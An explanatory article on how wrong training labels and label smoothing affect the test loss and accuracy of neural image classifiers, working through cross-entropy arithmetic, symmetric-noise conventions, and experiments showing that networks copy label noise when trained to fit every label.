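# Label noise, label smoothing and the test loss of neural classifiers

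## Wrong labels, smoothed labels and test loss

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and some of the labels are usually wrong, which is known as label noise. Label smoothing is a training technique that keeps most of each label's weight on the labelled class and gives a little to each of the others, whether the label is right or wrong. Wrong training labels raise a classifier's loss on new inputs, and smoothing can lower that loss or raise it further, depending on how many labels are wrong and how strong the smoothing is.

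Much of the experimental work uses two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes (M = 10). MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

### Probabilities, loss and accuracy

Given a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, the network computes ten scores, one per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. The probabilities are all above zero and add up to 1. A good network might assign 0.91 to frog and 0.01 to each of the other nine classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, c, which is 0.91 in this example.

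Accuracy is the share of held-out images (those not used in training) for which the prediction matches the true class, regardless of the network's confidence. Cross-entropy takes confidence into account. For each image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. The network put 0.91 on frog for the frog image, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.91, or 0.094. It would have been 4.61 at a probability of 0.01 and 9.21 at 0.0001, and it has no upper limit. The test loss is the average cross-entropy over the held-out images, scored against their true labels. A network that put 0.1 on every class for every image would have a test loss of ln 10, about 2.30.

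Two networks can have the same accuracy and quite different test losses. Suppose each gets 90% of the test images right, always assigns the same probability to its predicted class, and splits the remainder evenly over the other nine classes. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.105 on each image the network gets right and 4.50 on each it gets wrong, for a test loss of 0.545. If the probability is 0.999, the loss is almost zero on the images it gets right but 9.10 on each mistake, and the test loss is 0.911. Too little confidence also raises the test loss, which would be 0.913 for the same predictions with a probability of 0.5.

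A confidence of 0.9 is best here because cross-entropy is smallest when the network's outputs equal the target probabilities. For target probabilities qₖ over the classes and outputs fₖ, the cross-entropy is −Σ qₖ ln fₖ, and its minimum is the entropy of the target, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and ln 10 when ten classes share it equally. If the mistakes in the example fall evenly on the nine other classes, the probabilities for the true class are 0.9 for one class and about 0.011 for each of the other nine. Their entropy is 0.545, so the cautious network already has the lowest possible loss.

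*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this split. It divides a classifier's loss into refinement error, which depends on how well the outputs separate the classes, and calibration error, which is the loss added by wrong confidence levels. The two networks above both have a refinement error of 0.545, and the confident one also has a calibration error of about 0.37. Temperature scaling, a standard way to reduce calibration error, multiplies all the log-probabilities by one constant and applies softmax again. A constant of about 0.48 would turn the confident network into the cautious one without changing any predicted class.

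### Symmetric label noise

Now suppose that the frog is in the training set and its label may be wrong. Under symmetric label noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, whatever the input. The clean rate a, which is the share of training labels that are correct, is enough to describe this noise. The corruption rate is 1 − a. (Both terms follow *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* by Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020.) The frog keeps its label with probability a, and its label changes to "cat" with probability (1 − a)/(M − 1), which is 0.022 when a = 0.80. The probability is the same for every other wrong class.

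*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out that the phrase "20% symmetric noise" is ambiguous. Some experimenters flip 20% of the labels to one of the other classes, which gives a = 0.80. Others replace 20% of the labels with a class drawn at random from all ten. One draw in ten returns the true class, so only 18% of the labels end up wrong and a = 0.82. In general, replacing a share r of the labels this way gives a = 1 − r + r/M. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) states the same relation in terms of the corruption rate, r(M − 1)/M.

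| Stated noise, M = 10 | Clean rate if labels flip to another class | Clean rate if a random class replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both conventions are widely used. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) flips labels to other classes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which showed that networks can fit random labels perfectly, draws the new label from all classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) do the same in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, and explain in a footnote that 20% noise leaves 18% of the labels wrong. Sometimes the convention is unclear. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) define symmetric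 noise as flipping to other classes, but describe their experiments as replacing the label with "a uniformly chosen label 20% of the time", so their clean rate on CIFAR-10 could be either 0.80 or 0.82.

The difference between flipping and replacing labels is small at 20% noise, but at 90% it determines whether a model can learn anything from the labels. Flipping 90% of the labels gives a frog image a probability of 0.10 for every class, so the labels carry no information about the images, and no method that relies on them could beat chance. Replacing 90% leaves a probability of 0.19 for "frog" and 0.09 for each other class, which is a usable signal with 5,000 training images per class. *DivideMix* (2020), a method for training on noisy labels, reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at its best point in training with 90% of the labels replaced.

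### Label smoothing

Ordinary training uses a hard target, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a share s of the target, the smoothing rate, and spreads it evenly over all M classes, including the labelled one. For an image labelled "frog" and s = 0.1, the target in the order of the CIFAR-10 classes is

(0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.91, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01).

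The frog entry is 0.91 rather than 0.90 because smoothing spreads 0.1 evenly over all ten classes, including frog. Training minimises the cross-entropy against this target. The lowest loss it can reach on the image is the target's entropy, 0.500, whereas a hard target would allow a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Smoothing uses the label in the dataset even if it is wrong, so if the frog image is labelled "cat", the 0.91 moves to the fourth entry, which is the one for cat.

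The probability that the smoothed target gives to the labelled class is the smoothing weight, p. The conversions are

p = 1 − s + s/M and s = M(1 − p)/(M − 1).

With ten classes these become p = 1 − 0.9s and s = (1 − p)/0.9. Without smoothing, s = 0 and p = 1. A smoothing rate of 0.2 gives p = 0.82, and a rate of 0.5 gives p = 0.55. At s = 1 the target is 0.1 for every class and no longer depends on the label. Papers differ in which quantity they report. Müller, Lukasik and their colleagues report s, which they write as α, while Chen and colleagues report p, so their 0.9 is a smoothing rate of 0.111. The smoothing rate can also be negative. At s = −0.1 the labelled class gets 1.09 and every other class gets −0.01. These values are not probabilities, but they still work as weights in a loss.

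*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015) introduced label smoothing. With s = 0.1, it cut the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by about 0.2 percentage points. Practitioners use label smoothing for small gains like this and to keep networks from becoming over-confident.

The over-confidence comes from the hard target. Softmax gives the labelled class a probability of exactly 1 only if its score is infinitely higher than the others, so training can always lower the loss a little by widening the gap. With label smoothing of s = 0.1 and ten classes, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5.

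Smoothing can improve some measures while leaving others unchanged or making them worse. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached almost the same accuracy without smoothing (86.8%) as with s = 0.1 (86.7%). On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a smoothing rate of 0.05 cut the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. They also cite an English-to-German translation model for which smoothing raised the standard quality score from 25.3 to 25.8 but also raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so the loss increased too.

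The formula for p has the same form as the one for the clean rate when a random class replaces a share of the labels. The match follows from how Szegedy and colleagues describe the smoothed target, as the result of keeping the label and then, with probability s, swapping it for a random class. The target for the frog is thus the average of the labels it would receive over many rounds of such noise. Lukasik and colleagues point out that smoothing therefore seems to add noise to labels that already have too much, yet also discourages the network from being very sure of any one label, including a wrong one.

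### How often real labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose label disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five paid workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the given label. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. MNIST had 0.15%, CIFAR-10 had 0.54%, ImageNet's validation set had about 6%, and QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, had about 10%. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag.

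Later counts are higher. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12% of the labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label, so the figure depends on what counts as an error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) excludes the images on which the annotators were unsure and finds 11.1% of labels wrong using the same annotations and 15.7% using an older relabelling. The two sets of annotations agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. For the CIFAR-10 test set, Guo compares the official label with the most common of about 50 human votes per image and finds 0.8% of the labels wrong.

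Even if only 0.54% of test labels are wrong, they can noticeably raise the test loss. A network that assigned a probability of 0.91 to the true class of every test image and 0.01 to each of the other nine classes would have a loss of 0.094 against the true labels. With 0.54% of the labels wrong, each mislabeled image would have a loss of 4.61, and the average over the test set would rise to 0.119.

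Labels are wrong much more often in training sets that haven't been carefully checked. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. The paper also lists estimated error rates for two datasets gathered from the web, 20% for Food-101N and 38% for Clothing1M. Clean rates between 0.6 and 0.9 are therefore realistic, at least for cheap labels.

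The errors are seldom symmetric, though. In the relabelled CIFAR-10, workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other about 25 to 30% of the time, and when they mislabelled an animal, they mostly chose another animal. Symmetric noise at the same overall rate of 18% would relabel 2% of trucks as automobiles and 2% as frogs. Wei and colleagues also found that the chance of an error depends on the particular image as well as its class. Errors in automatic labels are uneven too. Simple rules label the text and tabular datasets in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), and errors are more common where the rules cover the inputs poorly or contradict each other.

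Experimenters inject symmetric noise anyway, mainly because they need to measure test loss against true labels at a known clean rate. To do that, they have to start with nearly clean data and deliberately corrupt the training labels. According to Northcutt and colleagues, a naturally noisy dataset leaves the researcher with a noisy test set too. MNIST and CIFAR-10 suit the purpose well. If their training labels are about as accurate as their test labels, a researcher who flips 20% of the training labels knows the resulting clean rate to within a percentage point.

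Random label replacement is also simpler mathematically. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that when a random class replaces a share r of the labels, the expected loss on the noisy labels is (1 − r) times the expected loss on the true labels, plus r/M times the sum of the losses for all M classes. The formula needs only one noise rate, r, whereas fully describing class-to-class confusions among ten classes takes 90 separate rates, and describing errors that vary from image to image takes even more. But random replacement is somewhat less realistic. When Wei and colleagues ran existing noise-handling methods on their human labels, performance differed consistently from that of the same methods on synthetic noise.

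## How wrong training labels raise the loss on new inputs

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs. Symmetric noise with a = 0.8 gives about 1,000 of them a wrong label, or roughly 111 for each of the nine other classes. If a network trained on these labels with hard targets is then given a new photograph of a frog, its output depends on how it combines the labels of similar training images.

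A network that averages the labels of many similar images gives a new frog a probability of about 0.8 for frog and 0.022 for each other class. If the network instead copies the labels of one or two very close matches, it assigns nearly all the probability to frog for about 80% of new frogs and to some wrong class for the other 20%. Real networks fall somewhere between averaging and copying, but the losses at these two limits are easy to calculate and very different. For simplicity, both calculations assume that the network would classify every image correctly if all its training labels were right.

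### Averaging

When a network can't tell a group of training images apart, it has to give all of them the same output, and cross-entropy is then lowest when that output is the average of their labels. A network that treats all frogs alike therefore gives "frog" a probability of a, and its loss against the true labels is

test loss = −ln a.

At a = 0.8 this loss is 0.223. Accuracy doesn't fall, because "frog" is still the most common label among the frogs as long as a is above 1/M, or 0.1 with ten classes. At a = 0.2 the network gives a frog a probability of 0.2 for the true class and 0.089 for each other class. It still classifies every frog correctly, but its loss has risen to 1.61. All of this loss is calibration error in Berta and colleagues' sense. The outputs separate the classes perfectly, but the probabilities for the true class are too low, so temperature scaling with a large enough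 constant could remove nearly all of the loss.

Noise of this kind also leaves the best prediction unchanged when the images themselves are ambiguous. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this by comparing pₖ, the probability that an image truly belongs to class k, with qₖ, the probability that its noisy label is k. In terms of the clean rate,

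qₖ = (1 − a)/(M − 1) + [a − (1 − a)/(M − 1)] pₖ.

With a = 0.8 and ten classes, qₖ = 0.022 + 0.778pₖ. A blurred photograph that has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog gets the noisy label "cat" with probability 0.489 and "dog" with probability 0.333. The gap is smaller, but "cat" is still more likely. The order of the classes can't change while the term in square brackets is positive, which again requires a clean rate above 1/M. The classifier that best predicts the noisy labels therefore also best predicts the true labels.

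Priebe and colleagues conclude from this that a network needs no correction for symmetric noise if its outputs converge to the noisy-label probabilities as the training set grows, because its error rate then approaches the lowest possible. Earlier theorems had established this convergence for some networks, including some with more parameters than training examples, given a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. Priebe and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without enforcing the convergence condition, and accuracy fell only slowly until the corruption rate neared 90%.

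The theorem assumes that the errors are symmetric. If every wrong label went to the same neighbouring class, that class would outnumber the true one among the labels once the corruption rate passed 50%. The theorem also concerns only the predicted class. An averaging network keeps its accuracy under symmetric noise, but its loss still rises.

### Copying

A copying network predicts the true class for a share a of new images and a wrong class for the rest, spread evenly over the M − 1 alternatives. Suppose it has the same confidence c in all its predictions and splits the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The loss is −ln c on an image it gets right and −ln((1 − c)/(M − 1)) on one it gets wrong, so

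test loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln((1 − c)/(M − 1)).

For accuracy a = 0.8, M = 10 classes and confidence c = 0.99, correct predictions contribute 0.008 to the average loss and wrong ones 1.36, for a total of 1.37. The total is 1.82 at c = 0.999 and 2.28 at c = 0.9999. Each tenfold fall in 1 − c adds ln 10 (about 2.30) to the loss on every wrong prediction. One prediction in five is wrong, so the average loss rises by 0.46. The average loss grows without limit as c approaches 1, while accuracy stays at 80%. Once c passes about 0.99991, the network has a higher loss than one that assigns 0.1 to every class of every image.

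| Clean rate a | Averaging: accuracy | Averaging: loss | Copying: accuracy | Copying: loss at c = 0.99 | Copying: loss at c = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.11 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.22 | 80% | 1.37 | 1.82 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.51 | 60% | 2.73 | 3.64 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.92 | 40% | 4.09 | 5.46 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1.61 | 20% | 5.44 | 7.28 |

Hard targets push c towards 1 on every training image, including the frogs labelled "cat". A network that copies these labels is just as confident about new images that resemble those frogs.

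Lowering the confidence c to a would minimize the copying loss, but for a = 0.8 the minimum is 0.940, still more than four times the averaging loss of 0.223. In the terms of Berta and colleagues, this 0.940 is refinement error. Rescaling the outputs cannot remove it, because the network's output for a wrong "cat" is identical to its output for a correct one. At c = 0.99 the network has a further 0.43 of calibration error.

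### Confusion matrices and noisy test labels

*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) claims that a network with enough capacity, trained on noisy labels, assigns new images of class i to class j exactly as often as training images of class i carry the label j. The paper supports this claim with experiments but does not derive it from how networks train.

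They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, split the dataset at random into two halves, trained a network on one half and tested it on the other. They chose ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, so that it could memorise every wrong label, and trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They then computed its confusion matrix, which lists how often images of each true class receive each predicted class. With 70% symmetric noise, the matrix should show 0.30 for the correct class and 0.078 for each other class if the network copies, but 1 for the correct class if it averages. The measured matrix closely matched the noise, as expected from copying.

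Their other test compared the network's predictions with the noisy labels of the held-out half. Under copying, the prediction for an image and its noisy label are like two independent draws from the same distribution. Both are the true class with probability a². Both are one particular wrong class with probability ((1 − a)/(M − 1))², and there are M − 1 wrong classes. The prediction therefore agrees with the noisy label with probability

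a² + (1 − a)²/(M − 1).

For a copying network, this agreement formula gives 64.4% at a = 0.8. An averaging network would always predict the true class, so it would agree with the noisy labels 80% of the time. With 70% noise, the two figures are 14.4% and 30%. The rates that Chen, Liao and colleagues measured followed the copying curve across the range of noise levels. Some points fell slightly below it, as expected from a network that also makes ordinary mistakes. The curve also fits the accuracies that *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* had reported without a formula.

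The agreement formula also explains why a copying network looks worse than it is on a noisy test set. At a = 0.8 and c = 0.99, its accuracy is 80% against the true labels but 64% against noisy ones, and its loss is 1.37 against the true labels but 2.43 against noisy ones. An experimenter who measures the agreement rate A can estimate the unknown clean rate a by solving the formula, which gives a = (1 + 3√(10A − 1))/10 for ten classes and a above 0.1. Ordinary mistakes lower A, so this method tends to overestimate the label noise.

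Chen, Liao and colleagues used the same reasoning to find correct labels. They kept the held-out images whose noisy label matched the network's prediction, since two independent errors seldom produce the same wrong class. At a = 0.5 the formula implies that 90% of the kept labels are correct, and the shares of correct labels they measured agreed with the theory.

A network that copies the noise in its training labels should reproduce uneven noise too. *TrustNet* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2020) extended the agreement formula to three other noise patterns and compared its predictions with networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one pattern the wrong labels clustered around a target class, in another around two target classes, and in the third only five of the ten classes had errors. The largest gaps between formula and measurement were 8.67, 4.06 and 2.97 percentage points. The 8.67-point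 gap occurred at 70% noise, where the network agreed with the noisy labels more often than the formula predicted.

### Copying without fitting every label

ResNet-110 did not fit all its training labels in the noisiest runs. Its training accuracy was 0.58 with 70% symmetric noise, 0.40 with 80%, 0.24 with 90% and 0.36 with 100%, yet the confusion matrix on held-out images still matched the noise. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute the low training accuracy to data augmentation, which randomly flipped and shifted the images on every pass. To fit a frog labelled "cat" among frogs with other labels, the network has to assign "cat" to a small region of the input space around that one image, and altered copies tend to fall outside it.

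These accuracies are low, but still higher than averaging would produce. A network that always predicted the true class would match a fraction a of the training labels, which is 0.30 with 70% noise and 0.20 with 80%. ResNet-110 matched 0.58 and 0.40 of them, so it must have fitted at least 40% of the wrong labels with 70% noise and 25% with 80%. With 70% noise, its predictions still differed from the labels of 42% of the training images. A network can apparently reproduce the mix of labels in a class without reproducing the label of each image. Chen, Liao and colleagues offer no theory of how this happens.

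The runs with 90% and 100% noise are weaker evidence for copying. When 90% of the labels flip, every class is equally likely for every image, so a network that guessed at random would match the noise just as well as one that copied the labels. When all of them flip, the true class never appears as a label, so a network would avoid it whether it averaged the labels or copied them. The runs with 70% and 80% noise are more informative because averaging would have given nearly perfect accuracy.

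### The mislabelled cats

Symmetric noise affects all classes alike, so it can't show whether a network's errors fall in the same classes as the wrong training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested this with noise in a single class. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two labels, animal and object, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the training labels wrong. They then trained a wide residual network until it fitted every label. The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, even though no training label had distinguished cats from dogs or deer.

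In another experiment they kept the ten original classes and relabelled a share of the training airplanes as automobiles, varying the share from 0 to 100%. A network that averaged out the label noise would classify all the test airplanes correctly until the share reached 50%, and all of them incorrectly above it. In the trained networks, the share of test airplanes classified as automobiles rose roughly in line with the share of wrong training labels. They also tried a random pattern of confusions, in which each class kept half its labels and had the rest changed to two other classes. This pattern also reappeared in the test predictions.

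Nakkiran and Bansal generalise these results in their feature calibration conjecture, which concerns classifiers that fit all their training labels. If the same type of classifier could learn to divide inputs into certain groups with an error rate of at most ε, from the same number of examples, then the mix of predictions within those groups should match the mix of training labels to within ε. More precisely, the probability of any set of one or more group-and-class combinations should differ by at most ε between the predictions and the training labels. The groups can be ones that the training labels don't identify, such as cats in the animal-and-object task.

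For symmetric noise, the natural groups are the ten true classes. The wide residual network has an error rate of about 4% when trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels, so the conjecture predicts that its accuracy after training on noisy labels will be within about four percentage points of a, or between 76% and 84% when a = 0.8. The condition on ε also explains one of the failures that Nakkiran and Bansal report. A simple fully connected network, which misclassifies 37% of CIFAR-10 even when trained on clean labels, didn't reproduce the errors accurately in the two-label task. It can't reliably distinguish cats from other animals, so it can't treat them differently. The conjecture also doesn't cover networks whose training stops before they fit the noise.

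Combining networks can undo much of the copying. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles, which pool the predictions of many classifiers, came much closer to the best possible classifier than their members did. Suppose many copying networks have a = 0.8 and c = 0.999 and make independent errors. By the loss formulas, each has a loss of 1.82. Averaging their outputs produces an averaging network, which gives the true class a probability of 0.799 and has a loss of only 0.22.

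Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted classes, as did Chen, Liao and colleagues in their confusion matrices. Their results support the copying model's accuracy of a, but do not test the part of the model that concerns the confidence of wrong predictions, which also affects the test loss.

### Why nearest-neighbour classifiers copy

Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for one simple method, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored input. The proof relies on one mild condition, that the nearest neighbours of random test inputs are distributed almost like random test inputs, with a discrepancy of at most δ. This condition excludes cases where a few odd training inputs are the nearest neighbours of almost all test inputs.

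If the classifier can learn the true classes with an error rate of at most ε, a new frog image and its nearest neighbour in the training set belong to the same class with probability at least 1 − ε. The neighbour is almost a random training image, so its label is subject to the same noise as the others. The classifier gives this label to the new image, so new frogs are misclassified about as often as training frogs are mislabelled. The two sources of discrepancy add up to at most ε + δ. The argument holds for a training set of any size.

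A classifier that takes a vote among many neighbours usually avoids copying wrong labels, because the correct labels outvote them. If it instead uses the label of one of those neighbours picked at random, it copies wrong labels again. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that neural networks that fit all their training labels behave in a similarly local way, but they don't prove it.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, 2024) proves a later theorem that applies directly to typical networks among those that fit every label in a noisy two-class dataset. When the label errors are independent of the input, the error rate on new data is close to 2ε(1 − ε), where ε is now the corruption rate. At 20% noise, this is 32%. The earlier agreement formula gives the same quantity, since with two classes the agreement is a² + (1 − a)² and the disagreement is 2a(1 − a).

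More data doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows. The error approaches the lowest possible value despite the noise in benign overfitting, rises to the level of random guessing in catastrophic overfitting, and settles between the two in tempered overfitting. They trained wide residual networks to fit all the labels in an animals-and-vehicles version of CIFAR-10. The test error increased with the noise and appeared to level off above zero as the number of examples grew, which they class as tempered. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is also tempered.

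### How closely networks copy

A classifier that fits every wrong training label need not copy those errors on new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that all classifiers that exactly fit their training labels retain the same amount of information about the label noise. They differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs, which Nikolaou calls expressing the noise. Nikolaou illustrates the difference by comparing five methods, none of them a neural network, on an artificial two-class task with 4,096 training examples. All five fitted practically every training label. The labels flip with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the input, so even the best possible classifier disagrees with 15% of them.

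| Method | Error above the 15% minimum, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lookup table for training inputs, majority vote for new ones | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

The lookup table and the nearest-neighbour classifier memorise the same wrong labels, but only the nearest-neighbour classifier applies them to new inputs. It copies the label of the closest training example, while the lookup table does little more than average the training labels. Gradient boosting is about halfway between the two.

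Nakkiran and Bansal observed that two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the test labels. Nikolaou shows that this equality is exact for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers. For classifiers that express almost none of the noise, it fails by the error rate of the best classifier. At a = 0.8, two copying networks would agree with each other on 64.4% of images, and each would match 64.4% of the noisy test labels. Two averaging networks would agree on every image, but each would match only 80% of the noisy labels, a gap of 20 percentage points. The equality can therefore serve as a test for copying when the test labels are noisy in the same way as the training labels.

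Ketha and Ramaswamy recently reported accuracies that can be used to check the copying prediction for neural networks. They trained each network until its training accuracy reached 99 to 100% or for 500 epochs, without early stopping, and scored it against true test labels. Their networks make some mistakes even when trained on clean labels, so the prediction has to start from the accuracy with clean labels, A₀. If a network copies the label of a look-alike that belongs to the right class with probability A₀, its accuracy is approximately A₀a + (1 − A₀)(1 − a)/(M − 1). The table gives each measured accuracy, followed by this prediction in brackets. MLP stands for a fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent, and CNN for a small convolutional network.

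| Clean rate a | MLP on MNIST | CNN on MNIST | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.9% | 99.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.82 | 87.4% (80.3%) | 87.5% (81.3%) | 67.4% (66.0%) |
| 0.64 | 73.3% (62.7%) | 69.4% (63.5%) | 51.5% (52.0%) |
| 0.46 | 54.2% (45.1%) | 47.1% (45.7%) | 34.5% (38.0%) |
| 0.28 | 32.1% (27.6%) | 28.3% (27.8%) | 20.0% (24.0%) |

None of these networks stayed close to the accuracy in the first row, as an averaging network would have. ResNet-18's accuracy is within about four points of the prediction for pure copying throughout. It falls below that prediction when most labels are wrong, perhaps because the network then also learns the classes less well. The MNIST networks do better than pure copying, especially with moderate noise. At a = 0.64, the fully connected network's accuracy is about 30% of the way from copying to averaging.

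The internal layers of these networks can evidently still separate the true classes, even when the final output reproduces the label errors. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simple classifier on the outputs of each internal layer, using the same noisy labels as the network. For every class, they found the directions in which the layer's outputs varied most across the training images with that label, and they assigned new images to the class whose directions fitted best. At a = 0.28, the best layer of the fully connected MNIST network gave an accuracy of over 80%, compared with 32% for the full network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the figures were about 44% and 20%. The method pools thousands of images for each class, so individual wrong labels have little effect.

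## How training time, network size and amount of data change the damage

Most of the networks in the copying experiments trained until they fitted nearly all their labels. Earlier in training, the same kind of network behaves much more like an averaging network. Network size and the amount of data also affect the damage, sometimes in unexpected directions.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

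In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and tracked its predictions for the mislabelled training images. Early in training, the network assigned most of these images to their true classes. Later, its predictions switched to the wrong labels.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at six levels of label noise from 10% to 60%. At every level, accuracy on held-out images rose and then fell during training, and the fall was sharper with more noise.

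Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, prove that this order must occur in a simplified setting with two classes. Each input combines a pattern shared by the whole class, like the wings of an airplane, with a patch of random numbers unique to that input, like the background of a photograph. The network has two layers, and gradient descent adjusts only the first. That layer's weights split into a shared component g, which measures the response to the class pattern, and a component hᵢ for each training example, which measures the response to that example's patch. The score for an example's label is roughly g + hᵢ if the label is correct, and hᵢ − g if it is wrong, because the pattern still points to the true class.

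Training then goes through these steps:

1. At the start all examples pull on the weights about equally hard. Every example of a class pulls on g, upwards if its label is correct and downwards if it is wrong, but only example i pulls on hᵢ. Correct labels are in the majority, so g grows quickly.
2. At the end of the first stage, g is larger than every hᵢ. The network then assigns all the training examples to their true classes, including the mislabelled ones.
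3. The correctly labelled examples now have a low loss and pull only weakly. The mislabelled ones have a high loss and keep pulling, which raises their private components. They may also lower g for a while, though never to zero.
4. The training loss can approach zero only if hᵢ overtakes g for a substantial share of the mislabelled examples. At that point the network has memorised their wrong labels.

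One of the paper's simulations has 100 examples, a 10% chance of a flipped label, a class pattern with a squared length of 400 and patches with a squared length of about 2,000. Of the 50 examples in a class, about 45 pull g up and 5 pull it down, for a net pull of 40 × 400 = 16,000. Each private component gets a pull of about 2,000 from its single example. The shared component therefore initially grows about eight times as fast as each private one, even though each patch is much larger than the pattern.

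The theorem also shows that once the training loss has converged, the error rate on new inputs is at least half the flip rate (or half the smaller rate, if the two classes have different rates). This bound depends heavily on the assumption that each test input contains the patch of some training example, with fresh random noise of the same variance added. If the test patches were entirely new and random, the memorised ones would matter much less, because two random patches in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The model thus assumes that test inputs resemble individual training examples, which copying requires, and doesn't explain where this resemblance comes from in real images. It also assumes that the total signal in the patterns is comparable to the signal in a single patch, and that label errors don't depend on the input.

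Han and colleagues checked for the two stages in a standard convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of mislabelled images for which the network predicted the wrong label first fell and then rose to 100%. They also mapped which pixels contributed most to the predictions. At epochs 1 and 41 these pixels were mainly on wings and car outlines, but by epochs 81 and 121 they were scattered and included the background.

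If training stops at the end of the first stage, the error rate in the model is close to zero. At that point, the training loss is below ln 2 (0.693, the loss at a probability of 0.5) for every correctly labelled example and above it for every mislabelled one, which supports the common practice of discarding high-loss examples as probably mislabelled. Nobody can calculate the right stopping time for a real network, so the paper recommends the usual substitute of stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out data.

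Stopping training early can bring real networks close to averaging out label noise. Mallinar and colleagues trained wide residual networks to tell apart two digits in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. When training stopped at the best point, the error rate on true labels approached zero as the training set grew, even with considerable noise. When training continued until the networks fitted every label, the error rate settled at a level roughly proportional to the amount of noise. A fully connected network on a two-class version of MNIST showed the same pattern, with early stopping after one epoch.

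In a regression task where the true answer is always 1 and the training targets vary randomly around it, the test error started to rise when the training error fell below the lowest error that any predictor could achieve on new data. Below that level, a network can reduce its training error only by fitting the random part of individual targets.

The same reasoning applies to cross-entropy. With a = 0.8 and ten classes, a network that has learned to predict every true class but has learned nothing about individual label errors has a training loss of 0.940, the entropy of the noisy labels. An average loss well below 0.940 on a large training set is therefore evidence that the network has memorised labels. A high training loss doesn't rule out memorisation, because the loss can be high for other reasons while the network still copies labels, as happened with ResNet-110.

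Time also affects the test loss through confidence, because hard targets keep pushing c towards 1 after a copying network's accuracy has levelled off.

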